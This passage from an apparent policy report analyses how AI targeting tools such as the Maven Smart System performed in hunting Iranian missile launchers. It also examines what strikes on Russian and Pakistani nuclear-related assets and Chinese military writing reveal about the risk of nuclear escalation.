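The figure for 15 March comes from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and counts launchers that Israel said it had "disabled", which need not mean destroyed. A difference in definitions explains much of the gap in early April. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that Israel did not count launchers trapped in blocked tunnels and caves, while the American total may have included them. If it did, of every 100 pre-war launchers, 20 to 25 could fire, another 25 to 30 were buried but undamaged, and about 50 were destroyed.

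The United States had few bombs that could reach deep tunnels, so it often sealed the entrances instead, burying many launchers and missiles inside. Iran then dug them out. By early May it had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, according to *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that Iran had repaired some damaged missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began.

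If the April total already included the buried launchers, digging them out cannot explain the whole rise from 50 to 70 or 75 per cent. The rest would have to come from repaired or new launchers, or from analysts correcting an estimate that was too low. Such a correction seems likely to explain at least part of the rise, because the new assessments suggested that American commanders had overestimated the damage. The White House and the Pentagon rejected both sets of leaked figures.

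No public estimate since May appears to count launchers. In November, American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, compared with about 2,500 before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. The United States had watched Iran through months of war and blockade, but its officials still gave a range 1,000 missiles wide and had low confidence in it, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?*

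Launcher hunting has improved a great deal since 1991, though by much less than the claims of early March suggested. Aircraft had no confirmed launcher kills in 1991. Even by the May estimates, Iran had lost a quarter or more of its launchers, which would be at least 100 if it started with 400 to 500. Secretary of Defense Rock therefore goes too far in seeing the Iranian campaign as a repeat of 1991.

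### What AI contributed

The best-documented AI tool of the 2026 war is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. The software company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models box and label each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen.

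Maven also includes a large language model, which during the war was Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question it in ordinary language and use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could ask for lists of targets by type, including missile batteries, and get new lists within minutes of a damage report. The system proposed hundreds of targets, ranked by priority and with coordinates, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

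Senior officials have confirmed that American forces used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said in March that "advanced AI tools" were sifting data in seconds. It is less clear how much these tools helped against launchers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in Iran.

The published figures measure how many targets a headquarters can process. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such gains matter most against buildings, radars and bases, which stay in place while planners work through the list. The White House counted 13,000 targets in 38 days. The breakdown Klare gives has separate totals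 for command posts, air defences and industry, but none for launchers.

Most of the claimed launcher kills are also Israel's, while the evidence about Maven concerns American forces. Hoffmann attributes the success largely to prewar intelligence on where launchers were stored and which routes they would take, and to drones that could circle over Iran almost unopposed. Israel's spies and smuggled drones also mattered, especially on the first day of the 2025 war. Once a drone is watching a tunnel entrance, a person can recognise a 20-metre missile truck on a screen without AI. AI probably helped more by letting a small staff follow more drone feeds at once and by cutting the minutes between a sighting and a strike.

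In the second week, the share of launchers destroyed stayed between 60 per cent and two-thirds, even though Maven was still running and the attackers had destroyed up to 80 per cent of Iran's air defences. This also suggests that recognising launchers was not the main obstacle. Iran was keeping more of them underground or out of use, where better image recognition could not find them.

The war also showed how outdated information can pass through a fast targeting system. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that American maps did not show that the building had been converted from military use. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and it is unclear whether AI had any role. A similarly outdated record of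 who uses a road or garage near a third state's border could lead to accidental escalation, whether or not AI had produced the target list.

### How far short of a disarming strike

To be fairly sure of destroying a force of 100 launchers, an attacker needs a probability of about 0.999 of destroying each one. The May estimates imply a probability of 0.25 to 0.30 in Iran. Israel's figure for launchers out of action in early April implies 0.75 to 0.80, which would still leave at least 20 launchers out of 100.

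Which of these is the better guide depends on how long a buried launcher stays buried. In a conventional war, a launcher that cannot fire for a month is almost as useless as a destroyed one. But a nuclear launcher that crews dig out after a month can still destroy a city, and its owner can threaten to do so throughout negotiations. The attacker could, however, strike again while crews are digging, as the United States and Israel did when they bombed bulldozers at the tunnel entrances.

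Time is an even bigger problem, because a disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours, and the campaign against Iran lasted more than five weeks. If the attackers really did destroy 60 per cent of the launchers in the first week, and destroyed the same share of the remaining launchers each day, that share was about 12 per cent, so 88 out of every 100 launchers would have survived the first day. Surprise probably made the real losses on that day heavier, but Iran still fired hundreds of missiles in the opening days, even though the attack had killed its supreme leader. Iran later fired 21 missiles a day at targets in the Gulf, which was a weak conventional bombardment, but a single day at that rate with nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe.

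The opening of the 2025 campaign should worry a nuclear planner more than any other part of either war, because it seems to have delayed Iran's missile response by several hours. It relied more on agents and hidden drones than on any software described in the public record.

### What would differ over China, Russia or North Korea

An attacker hunting for missile launchers in China or Russia probably could not use the drones that made the campaigns against Iran possible. Even over Iran, some areas were still dangerous for Israeli and American aircraft in the second week. Without control of the air, an attacker could not watch a tunnel entrance for days.

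Nuclear launchers are also exposed less often. Iran had to bring its launchers out repeatedly to keep up a bombardment, and the trucks that resupplied them with missiles gave away their positions. A nuclear launcher may need to fire only once, and destroying it afterwards achieves nothing. The Iranian figures therefore overstate an attacker's chances against nuclear launchers, because they include launchers that had already fired. In a crisis, however, China would have to move its stored warheads to the launchers by truck, and an attacker could watch those roads as Israel watched Iran's.

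A nuclear first strike would differ from the hunts in Iran in some ways that help the attacker. The United States rationed its tunnel-busting bombs over Iran, but in a first strike it could use nuclear warheads against tunnels. If Long and Green are right, it has also put far more effort into tracking Russian and Chinese missiles than the public knows. Neither advantage would help against Russia's submarines, or against silo missiles that Russia could launch on warning.

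North Korea would be the closest match to Iran. Its arsenal is small, and the United States and South Korea would have a much better chance of controlling the air there than over China. But Israel's infiltration of Iran would be hard to repeat in such a closed country. Suppose, for illustration, that North Korea had 20 nuclear launchers. If the attackers did as well as Israel claimed to have done by April, four or five would be left.

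A hunt for missile launchers in North Korea like those in Iran would require keeping large numbers of armed drones in the air for weeks, and some of them would search valleys near the Chinese border.

Project Maven began in 2017 by searching drone footage of the Middle East for militants' hideouts. The software has since spread well beyond that region, and US combatant commands and NATO allies now use the Maven Smart System. China therefore had reason to expect Maven in a war with the United States even before the first strike on Iran, and the campaign gave it evidence of how well American targeting works.

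In the short term, the war left the United States with fewer weapons to use against China. American forces fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, roughly as many as they have left, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten years' worth of purchases. Replacing them will take years. Planners also held back some tunnel-busting bombs from Iran because they might need the same stock in a war with North Korea or China.

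## Strikes that reached nuclear forces in Ukraine and South Asia

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the hunts for its launchers could not show how a nuclear state reacts when a regional war damages its deterrent. Russia and Pakistan have both come close to suffering such damage since 2024. Ukrainian drones hit Russian warning radars and long-range bombers, and Indian missiles landed near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Because Russia and Pakistan were the intended targets, their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how a third state would react. But both wars involved outside suppliers, and officials in the countries under attack blamed them.

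### Russia's warning radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. Its two radars belong to the system that warns Russia of a nuclear missile attack, and satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). RFE/RL puts the radars' range at about 6,000 kilometres, enough to cover the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf. A few days later, drones attacked a second station at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire there but no damage to the radar.

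Ukrainian officials said anonymously that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, missiles and drones in the south. That is partly plausible for Armavir. A radar of this kind sees in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides low targets. The lowest height at which it can see something is roughly

height = d² ÷ 2R

where d is the distance and R is about 8,500 kilometres, the Earth's radius enlarged to allow for the slight bending of radar beams. Central Crimea is some 550 kilometres from Armavir, which gives a height of about 18 kilometres. Drones and most aircraft fly lower than that. A ballistic missile such as the American ATACMS, whose 300-kilometre version Ukraine had begun firing that April, climbs higher. Acton's published calculations likewise showed that Armavir could see missiles over only a narrow part of the war zone. Orsk faces the Middle East and western China, and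 Acton found no military benefit to Ukraine in attacking it.

Washington formally told Kyiv that it was concerned about the strikes. They could "dangerously unsettle" Moscow, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Pohorilov (2024) in *US concerned about drone strike on Russia's over-the-horizon radar*. An American official quoted in Mind.ua's *White House concerned about Kyiv's strikes on Russian nuclear missile warning stations* said the United States did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Russia, but worried about how Russia would perceive attacks on its deterrent. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had damaged equipment whose main purpose is to detect an attack by the United States, which was supplying Ukraine but not fighting in the war.

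In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) judged that Russia's warning system had enough redundancy to keep working much as before. The greater danger was that Moscow would expect further strikes, or believe that Ukraine had acted on American orders to prepare for a nuclear war. Russian doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems. Acton thought such a response unlikely, but could imagine Russia making nuclear threats or raising its alert level to deter more attacks.

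Russia's public response was milder than that. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known about the strikes or even directed them. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to prevent them and warned of an "asymmetrical response". No change in Russia's nuclear alert became public. The Biden administration still let Ukraine use American weapons against Russian units attacking from across the border. In November 2024 Russia revised its doctrine to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, but the long dispute over Western missiles explains the revision better than the radar strikes do.

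### Operation Spider Web

A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled drones and explosives into Russia, packed the drones into wooden containers with roofs that could be opened remotely, and sent them by truck to places near the airbases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) gives the official Ukrainian figures of 117 drones and 18 months of planning.

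Russia had been using these aircraft to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Video from one base shows a drone passing beneath a cruise missile hanging from a bomber's wing. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to destroy aircraft that also belong to Russia's nuclear force.

Ukraine initially claimed 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives a much lower figure, based on foreign officials and image analysis. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* reports an American estimate, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports counts from satellite images and drone footage.

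| Source | Aircraft destroyed | Wider count |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's initial claim | not given separately | 41 hit |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | 10–11 | about 20 hit |
| Liang | 12 | none given |
| Janes | 12 | 2 more damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| The Insider | 15 | up to 23 affected |

The 12 aircraft in the Liang and Janes counts are seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a cargo plane. Only the Tu-95MS counted as a strategic bomber under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated the previous month that Russia had 52 of them, so losing seven cut that fleet by about 13 per cent. No image shows a destroyed Tu-160, Russia's other strategic bomber. CSIS cites an estimate that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.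 That much higher figure includes damaged aircraft and excludes the many bombers that were already unfit to fly. Russia still had its missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines.

There is little evidence about what AI did in the attack. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and switched to AI, which kept them on a planned route, and that the warhead went off automatically at a designated target. Janes identified the control software as ArduPilot Mission Planner, which can fly a drone between preset points and send data to a distant pilot over a mobile phone network. Janes thinks pilots probably took manual control for the final approach. Following preset points does not require machine learning, and the SBU did not say how many drones switched to AI or whether any of those destroyed an aircraft. Smuggling mattered more to the attack than software did, as in Israel's attack on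 Iran two weeks later.

Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled some of the attacks but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Putin told Donald Trump by telephone that Russia would have to respond, and Russia then carried out heavy conventional strikes on Ukrainian cities. It announced no nuclear alert or new doctrine. Starchak (2025) worried that, with arms control no longer working, the attacks could gradually make it harder for other states to predict how Russia would develop its nuclear forces.

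The attack also drew attention in the United States, a nuclear state outside the war. The next day, the US Air Force's chief of staff, David Allvin, wondered aloud how the country would cope with something similar. CSIS has since pointed to a severe lack of defences for American bombers. Both worried that an enemy would copy the method, not that Ukraine would use it against the United States. This is a milder form of the three-state problem, in which the danger comes from imitators rather than from the state that developed the method.

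### Four days in May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan came closer to a nuclear command organisation than either Ukrainian operation did. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Both sides then launched drone and missile attacks.

On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the capital. The base is in the same large military area as the Strategic Plans Division, which plans for and guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An American official quoted by The Week (2025) said that Pakistan most feared losing its nuclear command authority, and that it could have taken the strike as a warning that India could make that happen.

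Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the fullest early independent account, is more cautious. Clary notes that the division's offices are over a kilometre from the base. India knew what a strike so close to Pakistan's leaders would imply, but in Clary's words it "remained several doors away from the nuclear one". Clary found too little evidence to tell whether Pakistan understood the limits India intended. Indian media did report intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command systems next.

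Pakistan sent few nuclear signals. In April it threatened to use the "complete spectrum of national power" if India diverted shared rivers, which *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) interprets as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence were directly threatened. On 10 May, *PM convenes National Command Authority meeting amid tensions with India* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reported that the prime minister had summoned the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Asif then denied that it had met. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that whether the meeting took place matters less than the fact that nuclear command had become a subject of public discussion.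 Clary judged that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

The New York Times linked American alarm to the strike on Nur Khan. CNN's chronology, which Clary follows, suggests an earlier cause. After officials received "alarming intelligence", Vice President J. D. Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at about noon in Washington on 9 May, more than five hours before the missiles hit the base. The intelligence may have shown preparations to launch conventional missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but the public record does not show which. If it was a change in readiness, Pakistan raised its alert because of the conventional fighting, before any missile had landed near its nuclear headquarters.

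India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of 10 May. Pakistan thanked the United States for its help, while India insisted that the talks had been purely bilateral. Modi then said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India from striking again. Pakistan has kept its ambiguity about using nuclear weapons first, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) calls deliberate. The main change Pakistan announced was a new army command for conventional rockets in August 2025, which suggests that it wanted more ways to hit back without nuclear weapons.

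### Kimball's claim about AI targeting

In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that a state could use autonomous weapons "with AI-enabled targeting plans" against nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball says India launched such an attack in 2025 but gives no source. The claim combines a strike on a nuclear site, an autonomous weapon and AI targeting.

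The site is probably Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear weapons. Rumours of a strike there spread during the fighting, but India's air force denied them at the time, and Clary found almost no evidence for them. On 25 August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the conflict, discussed the matter in a lecture reported by The Wire. He said that India had not targeted the hills, but had sent loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha, about 10 kilometres to the south. These drones can circle for about two hours in search of a target and eventually come down if they find nothing. Chauhan supposed that one "must have come and hit one of those hills". The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) identifies it as a Harop, an Israeli-made drone.

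Pakistan rejected this account and said no strategic assets had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) is also sceptical of the whole lecture, saying it largely repeated the government's version of events. Still, Chauhan had little reason to invent an embarrassing accident. A strike on the hills is now plausible, but the evidence for it is one retired general's inference.

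The Harop can fairly be called an autonomous weapon because it searches for radar signals by itself. India may have hit a nuclear site by accident with such a weapon, but there is no public evidence that it used AI to plan an attack on one. India's army has described its AI tools in some detail. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), one tool used 26 years of data to track Pakistani sensors and the units they belonged to, and others combined intelligence from many sources or forecast the weather for artillery. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent in locating guns and missile units along the border. Neither account mentions Nur Khan, Kirana Hills or any nuclear site. The sensor-tracking tool might have helped to choose where the drones searched for radars, but no official has said so.

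The accident, if it happened, is arguably more worrying than a deliberate strike, because nobody weighed the risk beforehand. Chauhan concluded that both countries should remove nuclear sites from conventional targeting. A drone could still fall on one after a failed search, unless planners also kept such drones well away. AI-generated target lists could cause similar mistakes. According to an essay in South Asian Voices, rocket, artillery and missile units can have similar signatures. If an army attacked all 500 positions on a list that was 94 per cent correct, it would hit 30 wrong ones, and some of those might be nuclear-capable missile units.

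### Were the strikes large enough to test the theory?

None of these attacks led to nuclear use. One reading is that nuclear thresholds are higher than theories of entanglement suggest. Russia lost bombers and part of its warning coverage, Pakistan came under attack near its nuclear headquarters, and both responded with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports Chauhan's view that the India-Pakistan conflict left considerable room for conventional operations. His reasons were that India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, aimed its opening strikes at terrorist infrastructure, and did not try to capture territory, and that Pakistan attacked military targets first.

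Most of those reasons are limits that India chose to observe, so they support the opposite reading equally well. Theories of inadvertent escalation predict danger when leaders believe they are losing the ability to retaliate. Russia lost perhaps an eighth of one type of bomber, and no public evidence suggests that Pakistan lost any nuclear weapons. These theories predict nuclear alerts well before nuclear use, and it remains possible that Pakistan went on nuclear alert on 9 May.

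A few episodes that ended without nuclear use are weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the radar strikes, Spider Web and the May 2025 conflict each carried the same independent chance q of nuclear use. The chance that all three ended without it is (1 − q)³. If q were 50 per cent, that would be only about 13 per cent, so the three outcomes are fairly good evidence against a risk that high. If q were 10 per cent, it would be 73 per cent, yet a 10 per cent risk of nuclear use would be intolerable. Acton made the same point about the radar strikes in 2024, warning that an uneventful outcome should not hide the danger.

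### Suppliers and neighbours

Ukraine attacked the radars with its own drones, but Russian officials blamed the United States. Acton explains that Moscow regards NATO as a direct participant in the war and wrongly believes that Washington directs Ukraine's targeting. A week before the first strike, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had said that the United States neither encouraged nor enabled attacks outside Ukraine. AI would make such assurances harder to believe, because investigators can tell from wreckage who made a missile but not whose software or satellite data was used to choose the target.

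India and China have already argued over China's help to Pakistan. Debris proved that Pakistan fired Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles, and The Wire (2026) reported that in May 2026 Chinese engineers said on state television that they had worked alongside Pakistan's air force during the fighting. Whether China also supplied targeting data is still unsettled. In July 2025 India's deputy army chief, Rahul Singh, alleged that Pakistan had received "live inputs" from China on Indian positions, but Arab News' *China helped Pakistan with ‘live inputs’ in conflict with India* notes that he did not explain how India knew. China's foreign ministry responded that its cooperation with Pakistan "does not target any third party", according to Northeast Herald's *How China helped Pakistan during Operation Sindoor with real-time intel*. A year later Chauhan called the idea of real-time help speculation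 and described the engineers' presence as routine support for equipment that China had sold. He added that Pakistan had misplaced an Indian aircraft carrier group by 100 to 200 nautical miles, which suggests that any live feed was poor.

If Pakistan had destroyed a nuclear-capable Indian missile unit, India might well have blamed China on evidence no better than this. A war between India and Pakistan would then have damaged the nuclear balance between India and China, much as Ukraine's drones affected the balance between Russia and the United States.

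India's AI tools come closest to the three-state problem. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, said the tools were not directed at any specific country and would be available along all of India's borders, which include the one with China. Pakistan has bought almost 80 per cent of its military equipment from China in recent years, so software trained to recognise Pakistani radars has probably learned to recognise some Chinese ones. India would need less new data to use it against China than the builder in the Korean example would. China does not appear to have protested, perhaps because it keeps its nuclear missiles deep in its interior, where a tool that tracks units near the border would find few of them.

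## What nuclear states outside the conflict say and do

China is not known to have publicly protested India's AI tools or the Pentagon's software for finding missile launchers. If nuclear states outside a conflict fear such tools, the evidence is more likely to be in what their military researchers write and what their governments build. Far more evidence of both kinds comes from China than from any other state. It is evidence of the three-state problem only if the fear is of tools built for another war, such as one in Korea or Iran.

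### Chinese fears of American AI

In November 2026, The New York Times published the largest recent review of Chinese writing on the subject. Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. According to a summary of the review, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the newspaper that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

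Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make nuclear decisions "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". This is a forecast, and in 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any state meant to build AI into its formal nuclear decisions. An American president might also have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to respond to incoming missiles, so the researchers may have been thinking of retaliation as well as a first strike.

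The effect of such a cut on a Chinese launcher would depend on where the missile came from. In the earlier example of a launcher driving along a single road, where the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, deciding in 90 seconds instead of 30 minutes would reduce the number of warheads needed from 20 to 11. If the missile came from a submarine close to the coast and arrived in 10 minutes, the faster decision would reduce the number from 14 to 4.

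Chinese academics had raised similar fears several years earlier. In a 2018 report described by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it did not make a disarming strike possible. They wrote, for a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in both China and Russia. Their report came out two months after Reuters revealed the Pentagon's research on finding launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. In Saalman's summary, though, they fear only for Chinese and Russian launchers and do not mention a tool spreading from a Korean war.

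*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) surveys more recent Chinese work and finds two main worries about American AI: that it could help locate China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces for long-range strikes, and that it could give American missile defences better warning. Yuan relies here on *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), which accuses Washington of extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority. Yuan also says that American AI would undermine stability in a crisis, but the footnote for that claim is an unfilled placeholder that reads "Chinese sources here".

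Some Chinese authors also think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Chen and Zhu suggested that where states distrust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about an opponent's intentions. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements. In a Korean war, for example, better surveillance might show China that the builder's drones were staying on their side of the border, or that they had crossed it.

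### Tools built for North Korea, as seen from Beijing

Some states fear that weapons built against another state could threaten their own nuclear deterrent, and the clearest written evidence of this fear predates the current concern with AI. For *Entanglement*, Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017) asked Russian and Chinese specialists to examine the escalation risks that American writers had been debating mostly among themselves. For the Chinese chapter, Zhao Tong and Li Bin reviewed public documents, conducted extensive interviews and held a closed meeting with senior experts from the armed forces, industry and universities.

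Zhao and Li discuss reports that the Obama administration stepped up efforts in 2014 to disable North Korean missiles before launch, partly through cyber operations. Chinese experts, they write, worried that such methods "could be applied to China". This is a clear example of the three-state problem, but Zhao and Li give it only one sentence in their chapter and do not say how many experts shared the worry. Most of those interviewed thought that cyber threats to nuclear command did not by themselves make escalation more likely. A state could respond by planning to fire early, but it could also install a back-up command system that uses no computer network.

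The experts were more definite about THAAD, which they believed was really aimed at China. Two retired officers, Yin Zhuo and Yang Yi, had argued that China should be prepared to attack the system in a war with the United States, and Yin suggested making it the first target. Zhao and Li expected China to see such an attack as a justified defence of its deterrent. Washington and Seoul, believing that the battery threatened only North Korea, might conclude that China was trying to embolden Pyongyang. The two sides could escalate because they disagreed about which country the system was aimed at.

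Fast, manoeuvrable American missiles raise the same problem in flight, because for part of its path such a missile could be heading for North Korea, eastern Russia or China. Acton and colleagues report that Chinese experts had paid little attention to this ambiguity because they assumed the United States wanted these weapons to attack China's nuclear forces. In a Korean war, commanders who shared that assumption would be more likely to mistake a missile aimed at North Korea for the start of an attack on China.

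### Chinese lessons from Iran

China has often changed its armed forces after watching other countries fight. Kumar (2026) writes in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that the 1991 Gulf War showed Beijing how obsolete its weapons were, and that the Iraq War a decade later pushed it towards joint commands. If Chinese planners feared that the tools used over Iran would be turned against their own launchers, their studies of the war would be a natural place to say so.

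China showed some signs of concern after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Promotes Iranian Coverage and Showcases Advanced Weapon Systems* reports that Chinese state media featured experts who described the defences around China's own nuclear arsenal, and also promoted a Chinese bunker-busting missile, the Yunjian-1000. Editors evidently expected their audience to wonder whether China could suffer a similar attack, but the coverage was confident in tone.

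Chinese military studies of the 2026 war mostly treat American AI as something to copy. In Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, the analyst Tye Graham describes work by several military institutions. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology examined the Maven Smart System and described uses for AI at every stage of an attack. The university that serves China's missile force had published studies of a similar system before the war. Graham presents those studies as part of China's own modernisation rather than as a sign of worry about its launchers.

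One of these authors, Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science, gives China some reason to worry less. Kuang attributes the speed of American targeting to years of spying, mapping of routines and rehearsal, much of which the United States would have to repeat in China. Others drew lessons about survival, such as having back-up command posts that can take over when the main one is lost. They were writing about conventional war, but back-up posts would also help nuclear forces to retaliate.

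*150 Days of Iran War* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts believed the war had revealed American weaknesses. After the 2025 campaign, CSIS had predicted that China might become more suspicious of US and allied precision weapons in the region. The studies Graham describes offer little support for that prediction so far. Military censorship could explain part of the silence, but the studies in the New York Times review show that Chinese researchers can publish fears about the survival of China's missiles.

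### Russia, Pakistan and North Korea

In the 2017 volume, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote that Russian leaders had long worried that the United States could destroy Russia's nuclear forces with conventional precision weapons. The three specialists doubted that such a strike would work, but they thought Moscow might answer a large conventional air campaign with limited nuclear strikes, or even strike first if it believed the campaign was about to begin.

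The three specialists also warned that a local war could draw in the great powers. The Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 nearly drew in the United States and the Soviet Union because they supported opposing sides. The specialists expected Russian and American nuclear forces to be on high alert during a modern local war, which would make damage to a shared satellite especially dangerous.

Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine still allows nuclear use in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. A second condition, new in this form, allows nuclear use when Russia has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. Both conditions depend on what happens to Russia, so an attack meant for another country could in principle meet them if it strayed across Russia's border, but search software used only over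 Iran or North Korea would not.

Pakistan and North Korea are mainly intended targets of military AI rather than third states. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but the law is directed at the United States and South Korea. Pakistan could be a third state for Indian weapons built for use against China, but India used its AI tools against Pakistan directly in 2025, so a Pakistani complaint about those tools would come from an intended target.

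| Whose view | What they fear or study | Whom it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts in Acton and colleagues | cyber attacks on missiles before launch | North Korea, then possibly China |
| Chinese experts in Acton and colleagues | THAAD | officially North Korea; in their view, China |
| Chen and Zhu, in Saalman | AI that tracks mobile launchers | China and Russia |
| Ding and Jiang | AI in American surveillance and missile defence | China |
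| Military researchers in Stanciuc | AI search and faster American decisions | China |
| Military researchers in Breaking Defense | AI targeting in the Iran war | Iran; mostly a model to copy |
| Russia's 2024 doctrine | large air attacks and disrupted retaliation | Russia |

Only the fear of cyber tools is clearly about a tool built for one target being used against another. Chinese authors may write so little about this because they are not worried, or because they assume that any American system in Asia is ultimately for use against China. The THAAD and missile examples favour the second explanation. If that is right, saying that a tool is for North Korea would not reassure China. But the tool would also add less to China's fears than the three-state argument suggests, because China already expects the United States to build such tools to use against it.

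### How far to trust the writings

A study in a military journal is not government policy. Graham says that the articles on Iran do not prove any change in Chinese doctrine or procurement. A large collection of articles can also mislead. An earlier New York Times report used dozens of Chinese military studies to suggest a possible "major shift" in China's nuclear doctrine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* checked the report's Chinese sources and found little evidence of one. The 2026 review makes the more modest claim that Chinese researchers are afraid, which their articles can support more directly.

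Some of that fear may have come from the United States. Saalman points out that Chinese analyses of AI and nuclear weapons draw heavily on Western writing, and often summarise reports from it about tracking and targeting. For example, an American article may claim that AI can find mobile launchers, a Chinese journal may repeat the claim, and an American reporter may then cite the journal as evidence of Chinese fear. The fear could still be sincere, but the repetition would not be independent evidence that the launchers are in danger.

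Interviews have a different weakness. Zhao and Li found that many Chinese experts allowed to meet with foreigners may not know how China's nuclear forces operate. Their answers about how China would react to an attack appeared to be guesses rather than accounts of official discussions.

Authors may also have reasons to exaggerate. A researcher employed by the armed forces can attract funding by describing a serious threat, and one who speaks to foreigners may hope to win limits on American weapons. Articles written for other Chinese officers are therefore somewhat better evidence of fear than comments to an American newspaper, though neither shows what Xi Jinping believes. Some Chinese experts likewise suspect that Americans stress the risk of escalation to hold back China's military modernisation.

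### Why China is building more weapons

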